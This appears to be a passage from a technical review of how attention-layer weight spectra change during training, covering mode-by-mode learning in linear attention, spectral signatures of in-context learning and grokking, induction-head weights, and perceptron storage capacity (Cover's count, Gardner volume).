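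| Time | Strength of strong mode | Strength of weak mode | Loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.0015 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.0017 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.012 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| 12.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 2.00 |
| 14.7 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1.93 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 1.71 |

The loss barely moves at first, drops from 1.25 to 0.35 around time 0.76, stays nearly flat for several times as long, and then declines to 0.16. The weak mode grows exponentially throughout the plateau, but it starts so small that its growth barely affects the loss. Two examples are normally enough to determine a rule in two dimensions, but the final loss stays above zero because this network can only apply one fixed matrix to every prompt, whereas least squares would invert the covariance of the particular prompt.

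The effective rank of the matrix of strengths, in the last column, falls to 1.03 while the network learns the strong mode. It returns to 2 when the two strengths are equal. This doesn't mark a stage of learning, since the weak mode is then at 29% of its final strength. The effective rank then falls to 1.71, because the weak mode's final strength is more than three times the strong mode's. Ranking the modes by their final singular values would therefore reverse the order in which the network learned them. The size of the dip also depends on the matrix. In the query-key block alone, the singular values are the square roots of the strengths, and the effective rank falls only to about 1.26.

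### Why training waits

The length of the plateaus depends on the starting weights. Reducing the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays half-strength to 1.6 time units for the strong mode and 28.5 for the weak mode, but doesn't change the growth rates. The strong mode still takes 0.55 time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, and the weak mode still takes 8.8, so the transitions look sharper only because the plateaus before them are longer.

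The waits also require both factors of a mode to be small. If we hold $v_i$ at 1 and train only $u_i$, the equation for $u_i$ becomes linear, and $u_i$ approaches its final value exponentially with no initial plateau. In the example, the weak mode would reach half strength at time 4.3 instead of 14.7, still after the strong mode.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve a model of this kind, with the value matrix set to the identity and the query-key weights merged into one trainable matrix. All their input directions have equal variance, but some weight directions are still learned faster than others because the finite set of training tasks determines some combinations of weights better than others. For a simplified version with $D^2$ weights, they find that the learning rates follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, which also gives the baseline for random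 weight matrices. With four times as many tasks as weights, the law implies that the fastest direction is learned nine times as quickly as the slowest. With half as many tasks as weights, half of the directions receive no gradient from the training data. A staggered order of learning can therefore come from the sampling of tasks as well as from the covariance of the inputs.

### The assumptions behind independent modes

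The separation into modes relies on the shared eigenvectors and the aligned starting weights. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a related starting point, with query and key matrices proportional to the identity. It finds that training only rescales the eigenvectors, so a network that starts this way doesn't need to learn their directions.

Theory for simpler networks gives some reason to expect the same pattern in ordinary ones, even though they start from random, unaligned matrices. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a two-layer linear network whose initial weights have small size $\rho$ passes close to a series of saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at its minimum. The network stays near each saddle for a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$, then moves to the next in a time of order one. Between moves, its predictions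 use only the largest singular components of the target.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that deep linear networks learn a mode in time proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the mode's singular value in the target. This agrees with the inverse-square rule for in-context regression, where $\lambda^2$ corresponds to $s$.

The equations assume a learning rate so small that training is effectively continuous. In the example, gradient descent becomes unstable around the strong mode's fixed point once $\eta P$ exceeds 0.25. The weak mode takes 14.7 time units to reach half strength. Because the strong mode limits the step size, this requires at least 59 steps at any stable constant learning rate.

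Long prompts matter because chance correlations in a short prompt mix the coordinates, so an example that is large along the strong direction can disturb the prediction along the weak one. The equations omit this leakage, which shrinks as $N$ grows. With 20 examples, the correction from $\lambda$ to $\gamma$ is 30% for the weak mode, so the two-mode figures are approximate.

Whether the heads learn one after another also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. Ordinary gradient descent makes larger updates in strong directions, and Muon largely removes this difference. With Muon, the heads in the linear-attention model of Zhang and colleagues learn at the same time. The derivation requires a simplifying assumption, but simulations without it show the same result.

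### One drop or several

If the labels are single numbers instead of vectors, the block $V$ shrinks to one number that all the modes share. Zhang and colleagues analyze this case, in which the number of drops depends on how the model represents its query-key weights.

In their merged version, each head $h$ has one trainable query-key matrix $U_h$ and one value weight $v_h$. With $c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n$, the average product of label and input in the prompt, the prediction is

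$$\hat y = \sum_h v_h\, c^{\top} U_h\, x_q$$

The network has an unstable fixed point where all weights are zero and a set of stable fixed points where the loss is at its minimum. It leaves the unstable point after a time of about $\frac{\tau}{\lVert \Sigma^2 \rVert}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, where $w$ is the size of the starting weights and $\tau$ is a time constant, and the loss then drops once. Zhang and colleagues show that a conservation law also makes the query-key matrices of all heads nearly parallel, so eight heads learn a single matrix at eight different scales.

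The shared value weight explains the single drop. Near zero, every direction of $U_h$ grows at the same exponential rate, with a size proportional to $\lambda_i^2$. For variances of 2 and 0.5, the weak direction has one sixteenth of the strong direction's strength when the escape begins. In the model with separate value strengths, the ratio falls to about 1/240. Once the strong direction has increased the shared value weight, only one of the weak direction's two factors is still small, so the weak direction finishes later but at the end of the same drop.

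When all variances are 1, Zhang and colleagues solve the merged version exactly. Its prediction is $\sigma(t)\, c^{\top} x_q$, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{\left(1 + \frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau} - 1\right) + \sqrt{D}/w^2}$$

This is again an S-shaped curve. With four dimensions and 31 examples, it levels off at 0.86, and it would approach 1 with longer prompts.

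Standard transformers keep the query and key weights separate. In the simplest version of this, each head has one key vector $k_h$ and one query vector $q_h$, and the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \sum_h v_h\, c^{\top} k_h\, q_h^{\top} x_q$$

Each head can now align with its own eigenvector, and the predictor has $2^D$ fixed points, one for every set of eigenvectors the heads could learn. Zhang and colleagues used four heads and inputs with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In each of six runs, the loss fell in four drops, to the levels the theory predicts for one, two, three and four learned eigenvectors. At each drop, the key vector of another head turned towards a new eigenvector. The runs passed through only five of the 16 possible sets, starting from none and adding the eigenvectors in order of variance.

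If training stops on one of these plateaus, the network performs principal component regression, which fits a rule using only the highest-variance directions of the inputs. In the two-mode example, suppose the hidden rule adds the two coordinates and the query is (1, 2), so the answer is 3. On the plateau after the first drop, the network ignores the second coordinate and gives about 0.9 on average. After the second drop it gives about 2.4, which still falls short of 3 because the prompt is short. The network is already learning in context on the plateau, since it infers one coordinate of a new rule from the prompt, and the second drop extends that ability to the other coordinate.

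Separate weights also lengthen the waits, because each mode is now a product of three small numbers. If $v$, $k$ and $q$ all start at 0.1 along an eigenvector, the starting strength is again 0.001, but the size $s$ of each weight grows near zero as $ds/dt = \lambda^2 s^2/\tau$. The wait is then about $\tau/(0.1\lambda^2)$, which is $2.5\tau$ for a variance of 2 and $40\tau$ for a variance of 0.5. Starting each weight ten times smaller multiplies both waits by ten, whereas with two factors it only adds a constant. Some plateaus are shorter when heads have several key and query vectors, because vectors in the same head share a value weight, which has already grown by the time the first of them is learned.

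Mainali and Teixeira get a sequence of stages from a product of only two factors because their value block is a matrix, with a separate strength for each eigenvector. Stages therefore depend on the eigenvectors not sharing a factor, and merging the query and key weights leads to a single drop only when the value weight is also shared. Stages also require the input variance to differ between eigenvectors. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate weights and reports similar training curves for both when tasks are scarce. This is probably because the inputs have equal variance in every direction, as in the later work of Bai and Huang, so no direction is learned before the others.

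### Reading an abrupt drop

Olsson and colleagues found one bump in the training loss of language models at about the time that induction heads formed. In the solvable models, a single drop can occur because all directions share a value weight, because their variances are equal, or because one direction accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues observed both the single drop and the series of drops in versions with softmax, so the ambiguity is not confined to linear attention.

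A smooth loss curve is just as hard to interpret, because learning by modes can also produce one. Suppose the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with long prompts and a starting strength of 0.001. The first three modes produce separate drops in the loss. The fifth mode begins to rise before the fourth has finished, and later modes overlap more and more. The loss then declines gradually, even though each mode still follows the same S-shaped curve. Natural data often have many directions with gradually decreasing variance, so a smooth loss is no evidence against learning by modes.

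A network can also change sharply when its individual heads change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments in which many heads slowly develop induction-like behaviour and their contributions add up to a sharp transition in the whole network. According to the review, the link between specialized heads and saddle-to-saddle training is not fully established in realistic transformers.

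The drop may begin outside the attention weights. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes an attention model with two weight matrices in addition to the query and key weights, all starting from small values. In the first stage, those two matrices take on a rank-one structure, while the query and key weights stay near their starting size because their gradient vanishes to first order at zero. A researcher who tracked only the QK spectrum would see no change during this stage, even though the network was learning.

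Better evidence for learning by modes would come from which directions the model learns and when it learns them. Zhang and colleagues checked the directions by comparing key vectors with the eigenvectors of the inputs. The timing can be tested too, because under the inverse-square rule, halving the variance along one direction should roughly quadruple its learning time. If halving the variance did not shift the timing of a change in the loss curve, that change would need another explanation.

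### The spectrum of a trained attention head

These models describe how a few modes evolve during training. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a whole spectrum at the end of training, for one softmax attention head in the limit of very large dimension $d$. The head uses the same matrix $W$ for queries and keys, so its query-key map is proportional to $WW^{\top}$ and has no negative eigenvalues. It learns from a number of sequences proportional to $d^2$ to reproduce the output of another attention head with a fixed matrix $S_0$. This is ordinary supervised learning of a single target, without in-context regression.

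Their main result gives the spectrum of the query-key map, $S$, at the minimum of the loss:

$$S \;\sim\; \eta\, \max\left(0,\; S_0 + \delta Z - \epsilon I\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a scale factor and no longer the learning rate, $Z$ is a symmetric random matrix, and the maximum applies to each eigenvalue. Training on limited data has the same effect on the spectrum as adding noise of size $\delta$ to the target. Weight decay then subtracts $\epsilon$ from every eigenvalue and sets the negative ones to zero.

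Suppose $S_0$ has two nonzero eigenvalues, 3 and 0.8, and the noise level is 1. The noise alone fills a bulk from −2 to 2. The eigenvalue of 3 appears outside the bulk, at about 3.33, while the eigenvalue of 0.8 produces no outlier. Subtracting 2.5 removes the bulk and leaves one outlier at 0.83 times the scale factor. Subtracting only 1.5 leaves the outlier at 1.83 and a band of noise between 0 and 0.5, both times the scale factor. If more data reduces the noise level to 0.5, the bulk ends at 1 and the weaker eigenvalue appears outside it at 1.11. The same formula can therefore produce a low-rank spectrum, a noisy bulk or isolated outliers, depending on the amount of data and weight decay.

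Boncoraglio and colleagues found that, at $d = 200$, the predicted singular values agreed with those of heads trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, on data sets of $0.05\,d^2$ to $40\,d^2$ sequences. They present the formula as a claim with a sketch of a proof, and its extension to other amounts of data as a conjecture that their simulations support.

When the eigenvalues of the target fall off as a power law $i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma > 1/2$, the outliers emerge one after another as the number of sequences $n$ grows, the strongest first. With little weight decay and $n$ between $d$ and $d^2$, the excess test error can fall as $n^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}$. At this rate, halving the error for $\gamma = 0.75$ takes eight times as many sequences.

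This sequence follows the amount of data rather than training time, since the theory describes only the end of training. It therefore does not confirm the order of learning that Mainali and Teixeira derive. Another difference is that the eigenvalues of the target determine which features the head recovers first here, where all input directions have equal variance. In the regression model, the tasks have equal variance in every direction and the order depends on the inputs.

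The split into query and key factors also affects the final spectrum. Weight decay on the factors amounts to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, which subtracts a constant from each and sets the small ones to zero. Weight decay on a merged matrix penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, which shrinks them without setting them to zero. In simulations with a low-rank target, the factored head had lower test error than the merged one, even though the merged matrix can represent more functions.

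In this theory, the outliers correspond to learned features, and the bulk consists of noise and target directions too weak to produce outliers. This fits the large outliers that Staats and colleagues found in the query matrices of language models. They also found evidence that the smallest singular values of some feedforward matrices carry learned information. The theory does not explain this, and its model, which has a single attention head and equal input variances, does not include feedforward matrices.

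## Weight spectra while in-context learning emerges in nonlinear transformers

The solvable model predicts that an attention layer learns directions one at a time and that the marginalized effective rank dips with each one. Nobody has derived the same result for ordinary transformers, which use softmax and learn from text. Researchers therefore look for the pattern in saved checkpoints, and so far they have mostly found spectral changes that roughly coincide with a new ability.

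### Attention-only models with one to four layers

Mainali and Teixeira examined language models with one to four attention layers and no feedforward layers, like the small models of Olsson and colleagues. They tracked the marginalized effective rank of the QK and OV matrices, averaged over all matrices of the same kind.

In the models with two or more layers, the effective rank dipped shortly before or while in-context learning emerged, most clearly in the QK matrices. The curves with modes removed reached their minima one after another, as the theory predicts. The one-layer model did not learn in context and had no such dips, and the effective rank of its OV matrices rose steadily. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that this model was fitting noise or learning without separate stages. However, a steady rise is weak evidence of fitting noise, because one-layer models learn real regularities of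 text.

Mainali and Teixeira do not state how many training runs or random seeds produced these curves, and they report no statistical test, so we don't know how much the dips would move if someone trained the same models again. The one-layer model is also an imperfect control because it differs from the others in depth. The dips, like the bump in the loss, might only mark when the layers begin to work together.

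They also measured the subspace distance between the directions in each matrix during training and their final ones. This distance fell and levelled off early, often before or during the appearance of in-context learning and the main dips. They conclude that the network first finds the right directions and then adjusts their strengths. The solvable model is consistent with this order but doesn't predict it, because its directions are correct from the start and only the strengths change. The distance also measures directions on only one side of each matrix.

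### Spectral gaps before and after generalization

Mainali and Teixeira found that the directions settled late in a network trained on modular arithmetic. The subspace distance of the OV matrix stabilized long after the network had fitted its training sums, at about the time the error on unseen sums dropped. They attribute the late generalization to the delay in finding the right directions. Both experiments fit the idea that a network needs the right directions before it performs well, though this idea doesn't predict how long finding them will take. Mainali and Teixeira again don't report the number of runs.

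*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) reports a larger set of 36 runs. Xu trained two-layer transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with and without weight decay, using three seeds per combination. Twelve runs generalized, those trained with weight decay on four of the operations.

Xu's main measure is the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products among 20 successive updates to the attention weights. If the updates all point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are near zero. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that generalized, and by a comparable factor in only one of the other 24. Six of those 24 runs used weight decay on an operation that the network failed to generalize. The gap shrank substantially in only one of the six, so weight decay alone does not explain the decline.

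Xu interprets the decline in the gap as updates concentrating in a few directions, but the decline alone cannot establish this. Eigenvalues of 9, 4 and 1 have a gap of 3 between the second and third. That gap falls to zero if the eigenvalues become 9, 1 and 1, which is more concentrated, or 9, 4 and 4, which is less. Smaller updates also shrink the gap, because the eigenvalues scale with the square of the update size. The average decline in the runs that generalized was 40-fold, and updates 6.3 times smaller would produce the same decline with no change in direction.

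To learn what the leading update directions do, Xu shifted the weights slightly along each one and measured which inputs were most affected. For addition, the effect varied with the sum of the two numbers. Up to 40% of this variation was at a single frequency, compared with the 2% expected from an even spread. The directions were spread almost evenly over all attention heads, so looking at one head at a time would miss them. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more regular than the ones below them, so the gap doesn't always separate meaningful directions from the rest.

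A second kind of gap is between the largest and second-largest singular values of a query or key weight matrix. In modular arithmetic, these two values were nearly equal before the network generalized, and one became dominant as it did. Near-equality alone is not a warning sign, because the top singular values of a large random matrix are also close together.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes this gap as opening before generalization in modular arithmetic but reports the opposite order on two other tasks, Dyck and SCAN. In Dyck, a transformer trained on only 50 sequences of brackets predicts the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Three runs on each task generalized, and in all six the gap was still small when the model generalized and kept growing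 long afterwards. On Dyck, the three largest singular values of the query matrix started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 of one run, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001.

By contrast, the gap between successive updates had already shrunk on both tasks by the time the network generalized, by an average factor of 33 on Dyck and 43 on SCAN. The two tasks therefore agree better in their update spectra than in their weight spectra. However, the Dyck figures come from windows of only three updates, because these networks generalized so quickly.

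The order also depends on how generalization is defined. In this timing analysis, Xu used the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%, which was step 600, 1,400 and 1,000 in the three Dyck runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu required 98% accuracy in three consecutive tests, which runs with the same seeds and learning rate reached at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. An event at step 2,000 would come after generalization by the first criterion and before it by the second.

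### What weight decay contributes

Weight decay can open a gap between singular values without any new learning, because it shrinks the directions that training does not maintain. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a decay strength of $\lambda$, a component that the data no longer support shrinks as

$$\sigma(t) = \sigma(0)\, e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

The Dyck runs used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. At these settings, an unsupported singular value of 1.36 would drop to 0.75 after 600 steps, 0.34 after 1,400 and 0.001 only after about 7,200. Generalization at steps 600 to 1,400 would therefore come well before the gap had fully opened, as Xu observed.

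The same calculation may explain the different order in modular arithmetic. Those runs used the same learning rate and weight decay, but some may have taken as long as 5,000 steps to generalize. By then an unsupported component would have shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size. A gap that opens at a rate set by weight decay would appear before generalization in slow runs and after it in fast ones, even if the gap had no influence on generalization. Varying weight decay would test this, because doubling it should make the gap open twice as fast. Xu used only one nonzero weight decay value on Dyck and SCAN.

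The controls on these two tasks had no weight decay. Their singular values stayed nearly equal and they did not generalize, so we cannot tell whether the gap was missing because they failed to generalize or because they had no weight decay to shrink their unused directions. The modular arithmetic runs let us distinguish these explanations for the gap between updates, because some had weight decay and still failed to generalize.

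Besides producing misleading gaps, weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours solutions that fit the data with smaller weights over memorizing solutions with large ones. Xu suggests that this is why the networks use a few frequencies for addition. From the Dyck and SCAN runs, Xu concludes that weight decay compressed the spectrum of a network that had already generalized. These claims can both be true if weight decay affects which solution the network finds early in training and what else remains in the weights later.

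### Directions, strengths and the shape of the spectrum

A finding from language-model training seems to contradict the claim that directions settle before strengths. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights and two LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided the singular values of each weight matrix by their sum, which leaves only the shape of the spectrum, and compared this shape and the matrix itself with their final states. The shape settled much earlier than the matrix. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the shape changed quickly while the loss fell from about 10 to 4 and became nearly stable after about 1,000 steps, when the loss began to decline slowly.

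If the shape has settled and the matrix is still changing in ways other than overall size, its singular vectors must be changing. This puts strengths before directions, the reverse of the order that Mainali and Teixeira propose. The two results can still both be true because they concern different quantities. Take an early and a final matrix:

$$M_{\text{early}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{final}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

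Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1, so the shape of the spectrum has settled. Their rows span the same plane, so the subspace distance between them is zero. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 if they differed only in scale, is also zero. The weights have therefore not begun to settle by Zhang and colleagues' cosine similarity, even though the directions have settled completely by Mainali and Teixeira's subspace distance, which ignores how singular vectors turn within the subspace.

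Mainali and Teixeira analyze QK and OV products, whereas Zhang and colleagues analyze the separate weight matrices. If training applies the same rotation to the outputs of a head's query and key matrices, both matrices change but their product does not, and the head attends exactly as before. Some of the continuing change in the separate matrices may therefore have no effect on what the model computes.

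The shape also settles early partly because it is measured with cosine similarity, as the matrix is. By this measure, lists of positive numbers sorted by size are always fairly similar. The values 4, 2, 1 and 1 have a similarity of 0.85 to four equal values, although the two spectra are very different, while two unrelated random weight matrices have a similarity near zero. The shape therefore starts much closer to its final state than the matrix does, so comparing when the two curves approach 1 exaggerates the difference.

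*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Yunis (2026), reports that the top singular vectors become stable earlier. This would fit both findings, because a few important directions can settle early while the similarity of the whole matrix to its final state is still low. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 900 of 1. If the top singular vectors have reached their final directions and the other 900 are still unrelated to theirs, the similarity of the whole matrix to its final state is only 0.1.

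Zhang and colleagues did not measure in-context learning, so we can't tell from their runs whether it appeared before or after the shape of the spectrum settled. But a matrix's effective rank depends only on the shape of its spectrum, so any dip at the onset of in-context learning must come before that shape settles. The effective rank of QK products could still dip after the query and key spectra settle, if the two matrices keep their own spectra and only change how their strong directions line up.

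The shape can also stabilize while the model is still learning. In a simplified one-layer model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the change in shape at each step is eventually at most proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes their relative strengths less. The proof requires the weights to grow at every step, which weight decay can prevent. In an experiment with the 0.5-billion-weight LLaMA model, weight decay kept the shape changing more and lowered the final loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a description of training, not an indicator of performance.

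### The weights of an induction head

For the induction head, we can say more exactly which weight changes produce the ability. Muşat and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer a list of labeled items, then repeated one item and trained the model to predict its label. The diagonal bands in the model's weights correspond to the steps of the mechanism. In the first layer's QK product, the band lies just off the diagonal of the position block, so each position attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the band lies on the diagonal of the block that compares the current token with the token the first layer retrieved. The diagonal of the output matrix then converts the retrieved label into a prediction.

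Their proof that training stays within 19 dimensions explains why such simple matrices form. The proof is for a modified transformer in which each layer appends its result to the token vectors instead of adding it, and has one merged query-key matrix. Items, labels and positions are random vectors with $D$ coordinates and no preferred direction. The weights start at zero, and each update uses the average gradient over all possible data.

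Since the vectors have no preferred direction, applying the same rotation or reflection $F$ to all of them leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient $G$ of a block of weights then has to satisfy

$$G = F\,G\,F^{\top}$$

for every such $F$. If $F$ reverses the sign of coordinate $i$, the equation requires $G_{ij} = -G_{ij}$ for every other coordinate $j$, so all entries off the diagonal are zero. If $F$ exchanges coordinates $i$ and $j$, it requires $G_{ii} = G_{jj}$, so all diagonal entries are equal. The gradient is therefore a single number times the identity matrix. Blocks for positions can also contain a multiple of one fixed matrix, which links the position of an item to that of its label. The zero starting weights have this form and each update adds a matrix of the same form, so the weights never leave it. Counting the free numbers gives 3 for the first layer, 12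 for the second and 4 for the output, a total of 19. The model has $28D^2$ weights, which is 280,000 for $D = 100$.

The three numbers that are enough to form the induction head correspond to its three steps. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the head formed slightly sooner than before, which is direct evidence that the other 16 are not needed. They also prove that, in this restricted version, the three numbers always grow in the same order and the time the head takes to form increases with the square of the context length.

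Training can be confined to a few dimensions even when the weight matrices have high rank. For $D = 500$, the first layer's matrix is 1,000 × 1,000, and with small random initial weights its effective rank starts at the random baseline of about 800. When the induction head forms, 500 equal singular values grow together and the effective rank falls towards 500. Removing the largest of them leaves 499 that grow at the same time, so the marginalized curves would have no separate dips, and the drop in effective rank would not come from learning one direction after another within the matrix.

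The dips that Mainali and Teixeira report are hard to interpret as stages in the formation of induction heads. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the stages occur in different matrices, so averaging over layers would blur them. Real tokens also have very different frequencies, which breaks the symmetry the proof relies on and could make some directions grow earlier than others. Staggered dips might then reflect token frequencies more than the steps of the mechanism.

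### Detectors based on the loss

Other researchers look for transitions in how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland et al., 2024) uses the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. As $\epsilon$ becomes small, the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss rises by less than $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient (not weight decay here). If the loss rises as $w^2$ around a single weight, the region has width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the coefficient is 1/2. If it rises as $w^4$, the region is wider and the coefficient is 1/4.

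Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by taking noisy steps around the current weights and averaging the increase in loss. They did this for a two-layer attention-only language model and a transformer trained on in-context linear regression. They used flat points in the curve of the estimate over training to divide training into stages, then compared these stages with changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure. In the language model, the stages matched the learning of word pairs and short phrases, followed by the formation of heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads.

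The coefficient has one advantage over the spectrum of separate matrices. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix changes the singular values of both, but leaves the model's predictions and the exact coefficient unchanged. However, estimating the coefficient requires data, and the estimate depends on the sampling settings. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues later restricted the estimate to the weights of one head or to one kind of data, so that the curves of induction heads and other heads could be compared (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024). A revised version of the original paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), still describes the link between the coefficient and the model's development as suggestive. As with the effective-rank dips, the evidence is mostly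 that changes happen at the same time.

Xu uses a second measure of this kind, the commutator defect. Two copies of a network are updated on the same two batches in opposite orders, and the defect is the distance between their resulting weights relative to the size of the updates. It rose at least tenfold before generalization in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalized and in at least 14 of 15 on Dyck.

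The defect rises early, but the timing of the rise does little to predict when generalization will happen. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the defect rose at step 1,500, but one run generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a power law with a high correlation, but it relates the warning time to the time of generalization, which is unknown in advance. The two times are also nearly equal whenever the defect rises early. The false alarm rate is also unclear. Xu reports no false alarms because no control run generalized, but a false alarm would be a control run in which the defect rose. In modular arithmetic, the defect grew by a factor of 30 to 50 even in runs that did not generalize.

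Xu also tested causation by changing the gradients. On SCAN, removing the part of the gradient outside the directions that the network had used in an earlier run delayed generalization to about step 28,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in three unmodified runs. In modular arithmetic, the same change prevented generalization, so the network needs some movement outside those directions. However, removing part of every gradient could slow almost any kind of learning, so a fair comparison would remove an equally large part at random.

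### Evidence that would make a spectral change a signature

A spectral change is a signature of in-context learning only if it accompanies the ability when other conditions vary. The most useful controls would vary in-context learning independently of depth. Olsson and colleagues built a one-layer model that learns in context because its keys include information from the previous token. If the dips mark in-context learning, they should appear in this model and be absent from a two-layer model trained on text in which earlier tokens do not help predict later ones. The networks of Singh and colleagues offer another test because in-context learning appears in them and later fades, and a signature should change again when the ability disappears.

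Repeated seeds matter because every large model changes quickly early in training, and many measurements change during that period. If the onset of in-context learning shifts between seeds and the dip shifts with it, a shared learning-rate schedule cannot explain why the two occur together. Xu's three seeds per condition are a start, but the dips in attention-only models have no reported replication.

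An intervention would have to change the spectrum while altering the rest of training as little as possible. For example, a researcher could prevent the QK singular values from becoming more uneven while letting the singular vectors change freely. If in-context learning still appeared on time, the dip would be a side effect. The restricted training of Muşat and colleagues comes closest, but it fixes the form of the weights rather than manipulating their spectrum.

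Mainali and Teixeira propose using spectral measures to decide when to test a model for new abilities, which would require the measures to predict when those abilities appear. They identified the dips on curves where the onset of in-context learning was already marked. A forecast would need a fixed rule for what counts as a dip, chosen on some training runs and applied to others before anyone tests their abilities. It would also have to predict better than the training loss, which is recorded anyway and has a visible bump when induction heads form.

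## Storage capacity in theoretical neuroscience

Spectra describe how weights change during training, but not how much information the weights can hold. Mathematicians and physicists calculated that limit for simple networks decades before transformers existed. They started with the perceptron, which can store a set of labelled patterns if a flat boundary separates the two classes.

### Cover's count

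Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labelings that a perceptron can reproduce. With $p$ patterns there are $2^p$ ways to assign two labels. For a perceptron with $N$ weights, the number of separable labelings is

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

This holds for any set of patterns in which no $N$ are linearly dependent. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner's 1826 work in two and three dimensions.

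With 3 weights and 6 points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 possible labelings. With 3 weights and 4 points, it gives 14 of 16, as in the earlier example of the corners of a square. The perceptron in that example has two inputs, and its threshold acts as a third weight on an input that is always 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. For some of the existing separable labelings, a boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A slight shift of this boundary puts the point on either side, so each of these labelings produces two new ones. Every other labeling produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are $C(p, N-1)$ labelings of the first kind, and

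$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

For 3 weights, going from 5 points to 6 gives 22 + 10 = 32.

The threshold of two patterns per weight comes from the symmetry of a fair coin. Dividing $C(p, N)$ by $2^p$ gives the probability of at most $N-1$ heads in $p-1$ tosses. When $p = 2N$, there are $2N-1$ tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up at most $N-1$ times. That side is equally likely to be heads or tails, so half of the labelings are separable.

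The transition becomes sharper as the perceptron grows. With 10 weights, 91% of labelings are separable at 1.5 patterns per weight and 15% at 2.5. With 100 weights, the figures at the same ratios are over 99.99% and under 0.1%. Cover also considers random patterns that arrive one after another until the perceptron can no longer separate them. The number it can separate has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get $N$ heads, with a mean of $2N$. A perceptron with 1,000 weights therefore separates 2,000 patterns on average, with a standard deviation of about 45.

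Each random label carries 1 bit, so storing $2N$ labels in $N$ weights gives 2 bits per weight. The weights are real numbers with unlimited precision, so the limit comes from geometry, not rounding. The figure includes only the labels because the input patterns are supplied again at recall.

Cover shows that for any family of boundaries that is linear in its parameters, capacity is twice the number of adjustable parameters, whatever the shape of the boundary. Conic sections in the plane, such as ellipses, have six coefficients and therefore a capacity of 12 points.

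### Gardner's volume of solutions

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner approached the problem from the other side in the late 1980s. She took the labels as given and calculated what fraction of all weight settings reproduces them. Only the direction of the weight vector $w$ affects the output, so we can restrict it to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{N}$. The stability of a pattern $\xi$ with label $\zeta = \pm 1$ is

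$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\, w \cdot \xi}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The perceptron stores the pattern with margin $\kappa$ if $\Delta \ge \kappa$. The Gardner volume $V$ is the fraction of the sphere on which all $p$ patterns meet this condition.

At margin 0, each pattern defines a plane through the centre that divides the sphere in half, and the pattern's label determines which half the weights must lie in. With three weights, six planes cut an ordinary sphere into 32 pieces, one for each separable labeling in Cover's count. No piece corresponds to the other 32 labelings, so their volume is zero.

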